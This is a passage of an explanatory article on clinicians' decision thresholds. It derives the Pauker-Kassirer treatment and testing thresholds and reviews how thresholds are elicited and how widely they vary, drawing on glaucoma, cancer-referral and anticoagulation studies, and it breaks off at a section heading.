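# Clinicians' decision thresholds: how they are elicited, why they vary, and what they suggest about judgments of AI danger

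## What is a decision threshold, and what should set it?

A decision threshold is the probability of disease at which a clinician switches from one course of action to another, such as from waiting to ordering a test, or from withholding a treatment to giving it. Doctors often have to act before they know what is wrong with a patient, and most treatments that help people with a disease do some harm to people without it. The threshold is how sure a doctor needs to be before going ahead. In 1975, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought the idea into medicine, borrowing from the theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Researchers have since tried to measure thresholds for conditions as different as tuberculosis, leukaemia and blood clots.

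A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung, can kill, but the anticoagulant drugs that treat it can cause dangerous bleeding. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 people, nearly all of them practising physicians, written cases in which a patient had a 50% chance of embolism and no further test was available. In the version where treatment had the least benefit relative to its harm, 16 chose to treat and 25 did not.

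Both the doctors who treated and those who held back agreed that the chance of a clot was 50%, and they had read the same figures for what treatment does to patients. They disagreed about whether 50% was high enough to justify treatment. When the researchers made the balance of benefit and harm more favourable but left the probability at 50%, the disagreement almost disappeared, with 40 of the 41 doctors treating in the middle version and all 41 in the most favourable one.

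Two quantities are at work here. The probability of disease describes the patient, and symptoms, test results and the frequency of the disease all bear on it. The threshold reflects what is at stake in being wrong. A new scan can move the probability from 20% to 80% and leave the threshold where it was, while a safer drug lowers the threshold without any bearing on whether the patient is ill. A doctor needs both numbers. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a statistical model that gives a man a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer when nobody knows whether 40% is high or low. His doctor still can't decide on a biopsy. Phrases like "high risk" hide the problem. Major guidelines recommend drugs to prevent clots in hospital patients only when the risk is high, yet none of them gives the probability that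 counts as high, as Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*

### Deriving the treatment threshold

Pauker and Kassirer's derivation starts from four possible outcomes, because the patient either has the disease or does not, and the doctor either treats or does not. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. The unit can be years of life, money or a patient's own rating, as long as it is the same for all four outcomes.

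| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U₁ | U₂ |
| Do not treat | U₃ | U₄ |

If *p* is the probability of disease, the expected utility of a choice is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability and summed:

Treat: *p*U₁ + (1 − *p*)U₂

Do not treat: *p*U₃ + (1 − *p*)U₄

Only two differences between these utilities matter, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set them out as Pauker and Kassirer defined them. The net benefit, *B* = U₁ − U₃, is what a person with the disease gains from treatment. The net harm, *H* = U₄ − U₂, is what a person without the disease loses from it. Setting the two expected utilities equal and collecting terms leaves

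*p*B = (1 − *p*)H

and the value of *p* that satisfies this is the treatment threshold:

***p*\* = H / (H + B) = 1 / (1 + B/H)**

Treating has a higher expected utility than not treating when the probability of disease is above *p*\*, and a lower one when it is below. The threshold depends only on the ratio *B*/*H*, called the benefit-harm ratio, so a doctor can set it knowing only that, for example, treatment helps the sick nine times as much as it hurts the well. Side effects in people who have the disease need no separate term, because *B* is the benefit after subtracting them.

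With a benefit-harm ratio of 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose a doctor treats 100 patients who each have a 10% chance of disease. The ten who have it gain 9 units each and the other ninety lose 1 unit each, so the total gain and total loss are both 90. At a probability of 5%, the gain falls to 45 and the loss rises to 95. At 20%, the gain is 180 and the loss is 80.

The case for following the formula rests on average outcomes. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, an Institute of Medicine primer on the method, argues that because doctors cannot be right every time, they should choose the policy that yields the most good outcomes over a lifetime of decisions. But *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, 1999), looking back at the 1975 paper, judges that people accept expected utility more readily for programmes that affect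 whole populations than for decisions about one patient.

### What moves the threshold

A more severe disease or a more effective treatment raises *B*, which lowers the threshold, while a more toxic or burdensome treatment raises *H*, which raises the threshold. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. Clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can be fatal, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* suggests that the threshold for giving antibiotics for pneumonia may be under 10%. The same primer reports that many physicians would start anticoagulants at a 5 to 10% probability of embolism if the patient is allergic to the dye used in the definitive test.

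The threshold can also differ between two patients with the same suspected disease, or change in one patient from day to day. Withholding treatment harms a severely ill patient more than a stable one, so *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes a threshold that shifts as the patient improves or deteriorates.

The threshold also depends on values. Two people can accept every published figure on survival and side effects and still weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy differently. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a man with school-age children badly wants any lethal cancer found early, while a patient who dislikes invasive procedures would accept a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were higher. The formula gives a different threshold for each man's weights, and both thresholds are correct. It does not determine whether the doctor's weights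 or the patient's should be used. In 2018, Djulbegovic and colleagues criticized the original model partly for not addressing this question explicitly.

Their other complaint concerns cases where the "disease" is a future event that the treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot. If the clot supplies both the probability and the harm on the utility side, the calculation counts it twice. They recommend taking the underlying condition as certain and solving instead for the risk of the event:

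risk threshold = harm of treatment / relative risk reduction

Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of the people who take it a side effect just as bad as a heart attack. Its benefit equals its harm at a baseline risk of 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. For a patient who considers the side effect twice as bad as a heart attack, either threshold would double.

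Gouvernet and colleagues list other simplifying assumptions in the 1975 model: the patient has only one possible illness, a well-defined and effective treatment exists for it, and the harm and benefit of treating are fixed. A patient with a cough may have any of several diseases, and treating for one can delay the diagnosis of another. A doctor can include the harm from that delay in *H*, but has to estimate it.

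### Adding a test

In the simplest version of the model, the doctor cannot get more information. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, extended it to a doctor who can also order an imperfect test. Two thresholds then replace the single treatment threshold. Below the test threshold, neither testing nor treating is worthwhile. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

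Both follow from the same bookkeeping. A test's sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity (*Sp*) is the share of people without it who test negative. Compared with treating nobody, testing and acting on the result brings *B* to the diseased patients whom the test catches and inflicts *H* on the healthy ones with a false positive. Compared with treating everybody, it forgoes *B* in the diseased patients whom the test misses and spares the healthy ones it clears. For a test that is free and harmless, the break-even points are, as de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) show in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*:

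test threshold = (1 − Sp)H / [(1 − Sp)H + Se·B]

test-treatment threshold = Sp·H / [Sp·H + (1 − Se)B]

If the benefit-harm ratio is still 9, a test with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 has a test threshold of 0.05/8.15, about 0.6%, and a test-treatment threshold of 0.95/1.85, about 51%.

That is a very wide band around a treatment threshold of 10%, because a good test can greatly change a patient's probability of disease. Among 10,000 people with a 0.6% chance of disease, about 61 have it. The test picks up 55 of them and wrongly flags about 497 of the rest, so one positive in ten is a true case. A positive result therefore raises a patient's chance from 0.6% to 10%, the point where treatment breaks even. At the top of the band, among 1,000 people with a 51% chance, about 514 have the disease. Of these, 51 test negative, along with 462 people who are well, so one negative in ten is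 a missed case, and a negative result lowers a patient's chance to the same break-even point. Anywhere inside the band, one of the two results would change what the doctor does, so a test that costs nothing is worth having. A patient with a 30% chance should therefore have the test first, although the doctor should treat at once if no test existed.

Tests cost money and some of them hurt, which narrows the band of probabilities at which testing is worthwhile. De Rooij and colleagues note that the exception will typically concern patients barely above the test threshold, for whom waiting may be better than an invasive procedure. A less informative test also narrows the band. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes a man whose chest pain is so typical of heart disease that his probability of having it is 90%. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most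 physicians would start medical treatment well below 76%, so the test can't affect that decision.

### The cost ratio behind a threshold

The treatment formula also gives the value of B/H that would justify a given threshold. If someone acts at probability *p*, that threshold is right only if B/H equals (1 − *p*)/*p*. This is the implied cost ratio, which is how many times worse it must be to miss a case than to raise a false alarm.

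| Threshold | A missed case must be this many times as bad as a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower. He therefore rates a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues derive the 10% row from a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer. Nine of those ten biopsies are unnecessary, so the doctor rates missing the cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

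A threshold implies this ratio even if nobody had the ratio in mind when setting it. The ratio is useful because people can argue with it. A urologist may have no settled opinion on whether 1% is a sensible threshold for biopsy, but will probably have one on whether a missed cancer is as bad as ninety-nine needless biopsies. The table also shows why small differences between low thresholds matter. Lowering a threshold from 5% to 1% raises the ratio from 19 to 99, while lowering it from 54% to 50% barely changes the ratio.

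A treatment threshold of 12% means that a patient with a 12% probability of disease is on the borderline between being treated and not. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, a paper on tuberculosis testing, corrects the common misreading that 88% of the people treated under such a threshold are healthy. Most patients have a probability well above or well below 12%, and those well above it are mostly ill.

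### Four ways to arrive at a number

So far, this section has covered what a threshold ought to be. To describe the thresholds clinicians actually have, researchers use four kinds of number, whose names vary across the literature.

A stated threshold is a clinician's answer to a direct question. Mittman and colleagues, for example, asked hospital doctors what probability of a clot during a hospital stay they would consider high risk. A revealed threshold is inferred from decisions, either in practice or in vignettes (short written patient cases). The same team used a prediction model to estimate clot risk from the records of 47,889 inpatients, then looked for the risk at which half the patients received preventive drugs. Doctors tended to prescribe only above that risk, so they behaved as if it were their threshold.

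A calculated threshold applies the formula to the clinician's own estimates of harm and benefit. Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014), in *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, asked 242 physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh how often untreated tuberculosis kills or disables, how often the drugs do, and how bad each kind of disability is compared with full health. They used the answers to calculate weights for a missed case and an unnecessary treatment, and the ratio of the two gives the threshold. A prescriptive threshold uses the same formula with published data in place of the clinician's estimates. Sreeramareddy and colleagues' prescriptive threshold still relied partly on judgement, because they took the rates of death and illness from the literature but the weights for how bad an illness is from the physicians.

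Under the expected-utility model, a consistent and well-informed clinician would have the same number for all four thresholds. A well-informed clinician's estimates match the published data, so the calculated and prescriptive thresholds coincide, given the same values. A consistent clinician states the threshold that those estimates imply and then acts on it. Real clinicians' thresholds seldom all agree, and which ones differ gives a first indication of why. A gap between calculated and prescriptive thresholds suggests mistaken beliefs about the disease or the drug, or unusual values. If the stated threshold differs from the calculated one, the clinician either combines those beliefs and values differently from the formula or cares about something it omits. A gap between stated and revealed thresholds is harder to interpret, because a doctor who prescribes at an apparently low risk may have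 a low threshold or may believe the risk is higher than the researchers' model estimates.

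## How can a clinician's threshold be measured?

The easiest method is to ask, but a small change in the question can change the answer. Mittman and colleagues asked hospital doctors what probability of a clot they would consider high risk, with a slider from 0 to 10% for the answer. They also asked for the largest number of patients the doctors would treat with a drug to prevent one clot. This number can be converted into a threshold. A doctor who would treat up to 50 patients wants the drug to lower each patient's risk by at least 1 in 50, or 2 percentage points. The drug prevents about 37% of clots, so the risk without it must be at least 2%/0.37, or 5.4%. Doctors' answers to the two questions were unrelated, although both questions should produce the same threshold.

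Either question may be flawed. Calling a risk high differs slightly from being willing to prescribe at that risk, and the slider did not allow answers above 10%. Guideline writers sometimes ask more precise questions. *Application of GRADE*, which concerns a system for rating medical evidence, describes a panel on cow's milk allergy whose members gave both a testing threshold and a treatment threshold. The organisers specified that the doctor had the patient's history and first test results but not the result of the definitive test, a supervised food challenge. Without that detail, members might have had different tests in mind.

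Asking for a threshold directly also assumes that the doctor can express it as a percentage. Researchers can instead ask how good or bad each outcome is and calculate a threshold from the formula. In a standard gamble, a person chooses between living with a disability for certain and a gamble between full health and death. The chance of full health at which the two options seem equally good is the utility of the disability. In a time trade-off, the person says how many years of life they would give up to be rid of the disability. According to *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, both techniques are slow, mentally demanding and prone to bias. Rating scales are much easier to use, but nobody has shown that any of these techniques is better than the others.

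### Deriving a threshold from a doctor's own estimates

In 1983, the American researchers John Eisenberg and John Hershey published a method that infers doctors' thresholds from their decisions, so doctors don't have to name a threshold themselves. A doctor reads several cases, estimates the probability of disease in each and says what he or she would do. If the doctor would send a patient home at an estimated 20% and order a test at 35%, the test threshold lies between the two. Likewise, the test-treatment threshold lies between the estimates at which the doctor would test and those at which he or she would treat.

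A single case can be enough to locate a clinician's threshold if new information arrives partway through. Young, Fried and colleagues (1987), in *Do Cardiologists Have Higher Thresholds for Recommending Coronary Arteriography Than Family Physicians?*, presented hypothetical patients with chest pain to 235 physicians. Before and after learning the result of an exercise test, the physicians estimated the probability of heart disease and said whether they would recommend arteriography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. A doctor who declined at 30% and recommended the procedure at 70% has a threshold between the two. The cardiologists had higher thresholds than the family physicians and recommended arteriography for fewer patients.

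Ranges are awkward to summarise for a group. Suppose three doctors' thresholds lie between 10% and 30%, between 20% and 40%, and between 25% and 75%. Researchers originally reported the band that falls within the largest number of ranges, which here is 25% to 30%. Young, Eisenberg and colleagues (1986), in *Comparing Aggregate Estimates of Derived Thresholds for Clinical Decisions*, objected that no statistical procedure could compare such bands between groups. They proposed averaging the midpoints of the ranges, which gives 33% here and permits ordinary t-tests and confidence limits. They also described a weighted average. Weighting each range in inverse proportion to its width gives the doctor with the widest range less influence and lowers the average to 29%.

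Both averages depend partly on which cases the researchers chose. If every doctor saw one patient at 10% and another at 90%, every doctor who made different decisions about the two would have an estimated threshold of 50%.

One way to check thresholds derived from clinicians' estimates is to give the clinicians new information about a patient, which should leave their treatment threshold about the same. In *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, clinicians estimated the probability of influenza before and after seeing the result of a home test. Their treatment threshold was 63% before the result and 59% after it, and their test threshold went from 24% to 26%.

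The method works only if doctors act on the estimates they report. Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, cite several studies in which doctors estimated risks inaccurately. They add that thresholds based on such estimates are hard to compare, because one doctor may estimate a risk at 20% and another may estimate the same risk at 40%.

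### Fitting a curve to decisions

If a published formula can calculate a patient's risk, researchers don't need the doctor's estimate. They record doctors' decisions, plot them against the calculated risks and fit a curve. *Decision threshold models in medical decision making* (Scarffe, Coates and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 95 articles and found that regression was the most common way to estimate a threshold from decisions already made.

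If every doctor had the same threshold and judged risk identically, the curve would be a step, with nobody acting below the threshold and everybody acting above it. Real decisions produce a gradual rise. Logistic regression describes it with an equation, which in its simplest form is

ln[*s* / (1 − *s*)] = *a* + *bp*

where *p* is the probability of disease, *s* is the share of doctors who act, and the researcher picks *a* and *b* to fit the data. Half of the doctors act at *p* = −*a*/*b*. The larger *b* is, the closer the curve comes to a step.

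*A Method to Describe Physician Decision Thresholds* (Plasencia, Alderman and colleagues, 1992) applied logistic regression to data from 127 consecutive patients who had completed a treadmill exercise test at two hospitals. The decision was whether the doctor diagnosed coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart, as possible or definite.

| Share of doctors diagnosing the disease | Probability of disease | 95% confidence limits |
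|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.82 | 0.67 to 1.0 |

The group's threshold is usually taken to be the curve's halfway point, where a patient is as likely to get the diagnosis as not. Here it was 54%. The curve was very shallow, so a patient at 24% had a one-in-four chance of a diagnosis, and a patient at 82% had a one-in-four chance of not getting one. If 24% and 82% were the thresholds of two individual doctors, the first would consider a missed case about 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second would consider a false alarm about 4.5 times as bad as a missed case. With only 127 patients, the halfway point could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 70%.

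Regression can also show whether anything besides the probability of disease affects decisions. The doctors' hospital, seniority and specialty made no detectable difference, but a positive treadmill result and cigarette smoking were each related to the diagnosis even after the analysis adjusted for that probability. The treadmill finding is more puzzling because the probability already took the test result into account. Doctors may have given a positive result more weight than it had in the formula, or they may have needed less certainty to make the diagnosis after seeing one.

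A yes-or-no decision hides any doubt the doctor has, so Boland and Lehmann gave doctors a way to express it. They made up 50 patients with raised eye pressure, which can lead to glaucoma and blindness, and used a published formula to calculate each one's five-year risk of glaucoma. Specialists who had not seen the calculated risks rated how likely they would be to recommend treatment, on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Boland and Lehmann merged the seven points into no, unsure and yes, and fitted a separate ordinal regression for each doctor. This has one equation for answering at least "unsure" and another for answering "yes":

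P(unsure or yes) = 1 / [1 + e^−(α₁ + β*r*)]

P(yes) = 1 / [1 + e^−(α₂ + β*r*)]

where *r* is the calculated risk. The threshold is the risk at which the doctor is as likely to answer "yes" as "no", and solving for it gives

*r* = −(α₁ + α₂) / 2β

The threshold is the middle of the range of probabilities where the doctor is unsure. If a doctor tends to answer "no" below 10%, "unsure" from 10% to 20%, and "yes" above 20%, the threshold is 15%.

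Fitting each doctor's decisions separately gives individual thresholds, which varied widely in this study, but it requires cases on both sides of the doctor's threshold. Three specialists did not recommend treatment for any of the 50 patients, so Boland and Lehmann placed those specialists' thresholds halfway between the highest risk in the set and 100%, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

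### Vignettes and trade-off interviews

Researchers who write their own vignettes can set the probability of disease. According to Scarffe and colleagues, Ebell's team adapted Plasencia's regression in 2015 to estimate testing and treatment thresholds from online vignettes about five conditions, including influenza and pneumonia. In such vignettes, the probability varies at random and the clinician chooses to test, treat or do neither. The testing threshold is the probability at which half of clinicians stop ruling the disease out, and the treatment threshold is the probability at which half start treating.

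Researchers assign the probability in each vignette at random, so it has no systematic link with smoking or anything else that might sway the doctor. They can also vary such features on purpose. De Rooij and colleagues describe a South African study of tuberculosis in people with HIV, in which the treatment threshold was 80% for a stable hospital patient and 3% for an unstable one. However, the doctor has to believe the number in the vignette. A doctor who thinks 30% is too high for the patient described may act on a lower figure. The patient is also imaginary, so the doctor has less reason to worry about being wrong.

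In a probability trade-off interview, the interviewer changes how often a treatment causes harm until the participant no longer wants it. *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Alonso-Coello, Montori and colleagues, 2008) sets out a protocol for interviewing clinicians and patients about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The patients do not have the condition but are at high risk of developing it. Warfarin, an anticoagulant, prevents more of these strokes than aspirin does but causes more bleeding. The interviewer shows picture boards of what happens to 100 patients over two years. On aspirin, 8 have strokes and 2 have severe bleeds, while on warfarin 5 have strokes. The interviewer then alternates between high and low numbers of bleeds on warfarin, a technique called ping-ponging, to find the most that the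 participant would accept. Someone who would accept up to 12 additional bleeds to prevent 3 strokes rates a stroke as about four times as bad as a bleed.

Much of the protocol guards against bias. The starting number is random because it could influence the final answer. Participants first choose between fictitious drugs that differ only in how many strokes they prevent, and anyone who picks the worse drug is excluded. Clinicians are assigned at random to answer as a patient or as a doctor advising one, since people may choose differently for themselves.

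The range of numbers offered can also affect the measured threshold. The protocol builds on *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, a Canadian study of 63 physicians and 61 patients in which the patients accepted more bleeding than the physicians did. The patients' most common answer was 22 additional bleeds, the highest number available, so many of them might have accepted more. The new protocol goes up to 38 and then asks anyone still willing to take warfarin for their maximum. Alonso-Coello and colleagues also suspect that the Canadian physicians took account of warfarin's inconvenience, which the new boards describe in detail but the original boards did not.

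### Inferring thresholds from patient records

Medical records show what doctors did with real patients. Mittman and colleagues took the doctors' threshold to be the calculated risk at which half the patients received preventive drugs. They reasoned that an even split means benefit and harm seem balanced. This holds only if the calculated risk matches the doctor's own estimate. A doctor at the bedside may notice that a patient is frail or barely moving, which the records may not include.

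Doctors also see different patients. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* splits the variation in how often doctors order scans into a part due to how much their patients stand to benefit and a part due to each doctor's tendency to test any given patient. That tendency resembles a threshold, but a doctor could also have a strong tendency to test because they habitually overestimate risk.

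### Misjudged risk, different thresholds and noise

Suppose Doctor A would leave a patient untreated and Doctor B would treat the same patient. They may share a threshold of 10%, with A estimating the risk at 5% and B at 20%. They would make the same decisions if they both estimated the risk at 10% but A's threshold were 20% and B's were 5%.

Watching doctors A and B treat more patients does not show whether they differ in how they judge risk or in how they weigh the stakes. Suppose both apply a threshold of 10%, but A always halves the true risk and B always doubles it. A will start treating at a true risk of 20% and B at 5%. A regression on calculated risk will put their thresholds at 20% and 5%, as it would for two doctors who judged risk perfectly but disagreed about the stakes. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that different explanations predict the same data.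 The distinction matters in practice because a risk calculator would help two doctors who misjudge risk but would not settle a disagreement about the stakes.

The slope of a threshold curve is similarly ambiguous. Plasencia and colleagues' result at 24% could mean that a quarter of doctors had thresholds below 24% and always followed them, or that all of them had a threshold near 54% but applied it so erratically that each had a one-in-four chance of making the diagnosis at 24%. Hartz, McKinney and colleagues (1986), in *Stochastic Thresholds*, had proposed describing a threshold as a probability distribution instead of a single number. They meant this to cover both a group of physicians with different thresholds and a single physician who is unsure of the exact value, so the distribution alone does not show which one it describes.

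To tell them apart, researchers need many decisions from each doctor. If each doctor's curve is steep and the group's curve is shallow, the doctors have different thresholds. In Boland and Lehmann's study, the individual fits had an average R² of only 0.40, where 1 is a perfect fit. Some of the scatter may be noise, but a specialist who consistently gave more weight to corneal thickness than the formula does would also appear inconsistent. Showing doctors the same case twice would help distinguish the two, because a doctor with unusual but steady views should give the same answer both times.

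| Method | Does it separate misjudged risk from a different threshold? | Does it separate differences between doctors from noise within each? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Yes, because there is no patient to misjudge | Only if each doctor answers more than once |
| Doctor's own estimates and decisions | Yes, if doctors act on the estimates they report | Only with many cases per doctor |
| Regression on calculated risk, all doctors pooled | No | No |
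| Regression on calculated risk, one doctor at a time | No | Partly, and better with repeated cases |
| Vignettes that state the probability | Yes, if doctors believe it | Only with many cases per doctor |
| Probability trade-off interview | Yes, if participants accept the stated risks | Only with repeat interviews |
| Records of treatment alone | No | Only with many patients per doctor |

Asking doctors for both a probability estimate and a decision can help show whether they misjudged the probability. In *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, general practitioners estimated the probability of disease and chose between treating symptoms, investigating further and starting treatment. The researchers compared each decision with the true probability and with the doctor's own estimate. If a doctor overestimates the risk and treats accordingly, the decision will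 match the estimate but not the true probability. However, the researchers chose the thresholds for this comparison. They took treatment to be the right response to an estimate above 70% for appendicitis and above 40% for a sore throat, so a doctor with a different threshold could seem to be ignoring their own estimate.

Records can also separate judgement from thresholds if they show who was ill, whatever the doctor decided. Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, used such records from Danish general practice. Laboratory tests for urinary infections take several days, so doctors must decide about antibiotics before they know the result. A doctor with a lower threshold than an equally well-informed colleague treats more of the infected patients and more of the uninfected ones, whereas a doctor with better information can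 treat more of the infected and fewer of the uninfected.

Counting treatments can mislead because clinicians with the same threshold may treat different numbers of patients if they differ in diagnostic skill. Suppose 15 of 100 patients have pneumonia, and two radiologists both diagnose it whenever they think the probability is at least 10%. One reads X-rays perfectly and diagnoses 15 patients. The other learns nothing from the X-rays, gives everyone a 15% chance and diagnoses all 100. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* describes a smaller effect of this kind among real radiologists. They appeared to consider a missed pneumonia worse than an unnecessary treatment, which led the less skilled to diagnose more patients.

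Earlier researchers often avoided having to separate skill from preferences by assuming that only one of them varied. Ribers and Ullrich point out that Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail decisions treated judges as equally good at predicting risk, while Currie and MacLeod's study of caesarean sections treated doctors as having the same preferences. Ribers and Ullrich let both vary. For each clinic, they estimated how noisy the doctors' information was and how heavily the doctors weighed the antibiotic resistance that each prescription promotes. On average, clinics valued that harm at 0.56 of the benefit of curing one patient. Prescribing does the harm whether or not the patient is infected but brings the benefit only if the patient is, so the break-even probability of infection is 56%. The weights varied between clinics, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Skill also varied, and over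 a third of clinics made no use of the information about risk in patients' personal characteristics and medical histories.

These estimates assume that the machine-learning predictions of infection are unbiased for each clinic's patients. For nearly all clinics, statistical tests did not reject this assumption. The records also cover only patients whose urine samples doctors chose to send to a laboratory, although Ribers and Ullrich found evidence that rapid test results in the clinic were unlikely to have driven that choice.

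## How far apart are the thresholds of different clinicians?

Thresholds should change with the patient's situation, but clinicians also set different thresholds for the same patient. One doctor will often act at half the probability another requires, and some colleagues disagree by far more.

### Glaucoma specialists reading the same cases

The 58 doctors in Boland and Lehmann's study, nearly all of them glaucoma experts, read the same 50 cases. They belonged to the American Glaucoma Society and devoted an average of 77% of their practice to the disease. Two said they treated everyone with an eye pressure above 21 millimetres of mercury. The researchers excluded these two for not weighing the overall risk, although a doctor who treats everyone arguably has the lowest threshold.

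The other 56 had an average threshold of a 23% risk of glaucoma within five years. Their most common thresholds were between 10% and 20%, close to the 15% suggested by expert opinion and the 10% from a formal decision analysis. Some doctors recommended treatment in almost every case and others in almost none. The researchers fitted a curve to the thresholds, in which the middle half of the doctors fall between roughly 13% and 29%. The treatment lowers a patient's risk by the same fraction whoever prescribes it, so a doctor with a 13% threshold considers glaucoma about twice as bad, relative to the burden of treatment, as a doctor with a 29% threshold does, if both judge risk correctly.

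The average depends partly on the somewhat arbitrary threshold that the researchers assigned to the three doctors who recommended treatment for nobody. They set it halfway between the highest risk among the cases and 100%. The cases with a risk above 15% had an average risk of 26%, so the highest risk was at least 26% and the assigned threshold was at least 63%. Without these three doctors, the average would be about 21% or lower, but the most common values would not change.

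Some of the spread may come from doctors misjudging the risk, since 31 of the 58 never used a risk calculator in their practice. Still, the doctors' answers followed the calculated risk fairly well. When a doctor gave different answers about two patients, the patient the doctor was keener to treat had the higher calculated risk about 81% of the time.

### Cancer referrals in English general practice

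Simulated cases can't show whether such differences persist in ordinary practice, where doctors have colleagues, guidelines and full waiting rooms. General practitioners in England can refer patients with suspected cancer to a specialist by a fast-track route. Burton, McLernon and Lee (2017), in *Distinguishing variation in referral accuracy from referral threshold*, analysed five years of these referrals from 5,479 practices, which had recorded more than a million new cancers.

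They separated thresholds from accuracy, as Ribers and Ullrich did with antibiotics, by comparing the share of patients with cancer whom each practice referred with the share of patients without cancer whom it referred. On average, practices fast-tracked 47% of the patients who turned out to have cancer and 12% of those who had suspicious symptoms but no cancer.

Thresholds varied more than accuracy did. After allowing for chance, 1,091 practices had unusually low thresholds and 928 had unusually high ones, together 37% of the total. Only 22% were unusually accurate or inaccurate. Accuracy was modestly associated with the age of a practice's patients, how often they got cancer and how poor their neighbourhoods were, but thresholds weren't associated with any of these. The kind of patients a practice sees therefore doesn't seem to explain its threshold.

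Burton and colleagues had no count of patients who had symptoms but neither cancer nor a referral, so they estimated it by assuming that 3% of people with suspicious symptoms have cancer. Their figures also describe whole practices of two to thirty doctors. If a cautious doctor and a relaxed one share a practice, their referrals average out, so individual doctors probably differ more than practices do. Arora, Rayna and Kostopoulou (2025), who tested 200 British general practitioners with vignettes about bowel cancer, cite earlier research suggesting that a doctor's inclination to refer is fairly stable. If so, temporary changes in doctors' judgment don't fully explain the differences between practices.

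Lower thresholds add substantially to specialists' workload. If every practice behaved like the fifth of practices with the highest referral rates, the fast-track route would detect 3.3% more cancers, but specialists would receive 36.9% more urgent referrals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an earlier diagnosis helps and on what else the specialists could do with their time.

### Trading strokes for bleeds

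Interviewers can prevent disagreement about risk by telling everyone the same figures. In *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, interviewers told Canadian physicians and patients that, of 100 untreated people with atrial fibrillation, 12 would have a stroke within two years and 3 would have a severe bleed. Warfarin would reduce the strokes to 4. In return, the physicians would accept an average of 10.3 additional bleeds (standard deviation 6.1), and the patients would accept an average of 17.4 (standard deviation 7.1).

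In a commentary accompanying the study, Tom Fahey, a British lecturer in primary care, reported that individual answers in both groups ranged from 1 additional bleed to 22, the highest number offered. A physician who would accept one bleed but not two in order to prevent eight strokes must consider a bleed more than four times as bad as a stroke, unless the inconvenience of warfarin weighs heavily. A physician who would accept 22 considers a stroke at least 2.75 times as bad as a bleed. These two physicians would advise many patients differently even if they agreed on each patient's risks of stroke and bleeding.

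The interviewers also asked the reverse question, how many strokes warfarin would have to prevent to justify two additional bleeds. Physicians required an average of 2.5 (range 1 to 6), and patients 1.8 (range 1 to 11). Preventing a single stroke was enough for 74% of patients but only 38% of physicians.

The number of bleeds physicians would accept to prevent one stroke also depended on the drug. For warfarin, which would prevent eight strokes, they accepted 10.3 bleeds on average, or 1.3 per stroke. For aspirin, which would prevent three strokes, the same physicians accepted 6.7 on average, or 2.2 per stroke. A physician's answer about one drug is therefore a poor guide to how many bleeds they would accept per stroke in general. Experience may matter too, since physicians who saw more patients with atrial fibrillation accepted more bleeding.

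The interviews that Alonso-Coello and colleagues had planned in Spain produced different results for patients but similar results for physicians. In *Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation*, 96 physicians and 96 outpatients said how many additional bleeds they would accept to prevent three strokes. The median was 10 in both groups, but answers ranged from 0 to 50 among physicians and from 0 to 100 among patients.

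Doctors and patients had similar medians, but one cluster of patients would accept more than 35 bleeds, and the physicians had no such cluster. The physicians also disagreed widely among themselves. The median physician rated a stroke as about three times as bad as a bleed, while the one who would accept 50 bleeds to prevent three strokes rated it as about seventeen times as bad. At the other extreme, a physician who answered 0 would not accept even one bleed to prevent three strokes.

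The two studies therefore conflict on whether patients tolerate more bleeding than physicians do. In Canada, 57% of patients would accept 22 or more additional bleeds with warfarin, so comparing averages in one study and medians in the other cannot be the only reason for the conflict. One interviewer saw all the Canadian physicians and another saw all the patients, which may have contributed to the gap between the two groups but would not explain the wide range among the physicians.

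### One maternity unit in Paris

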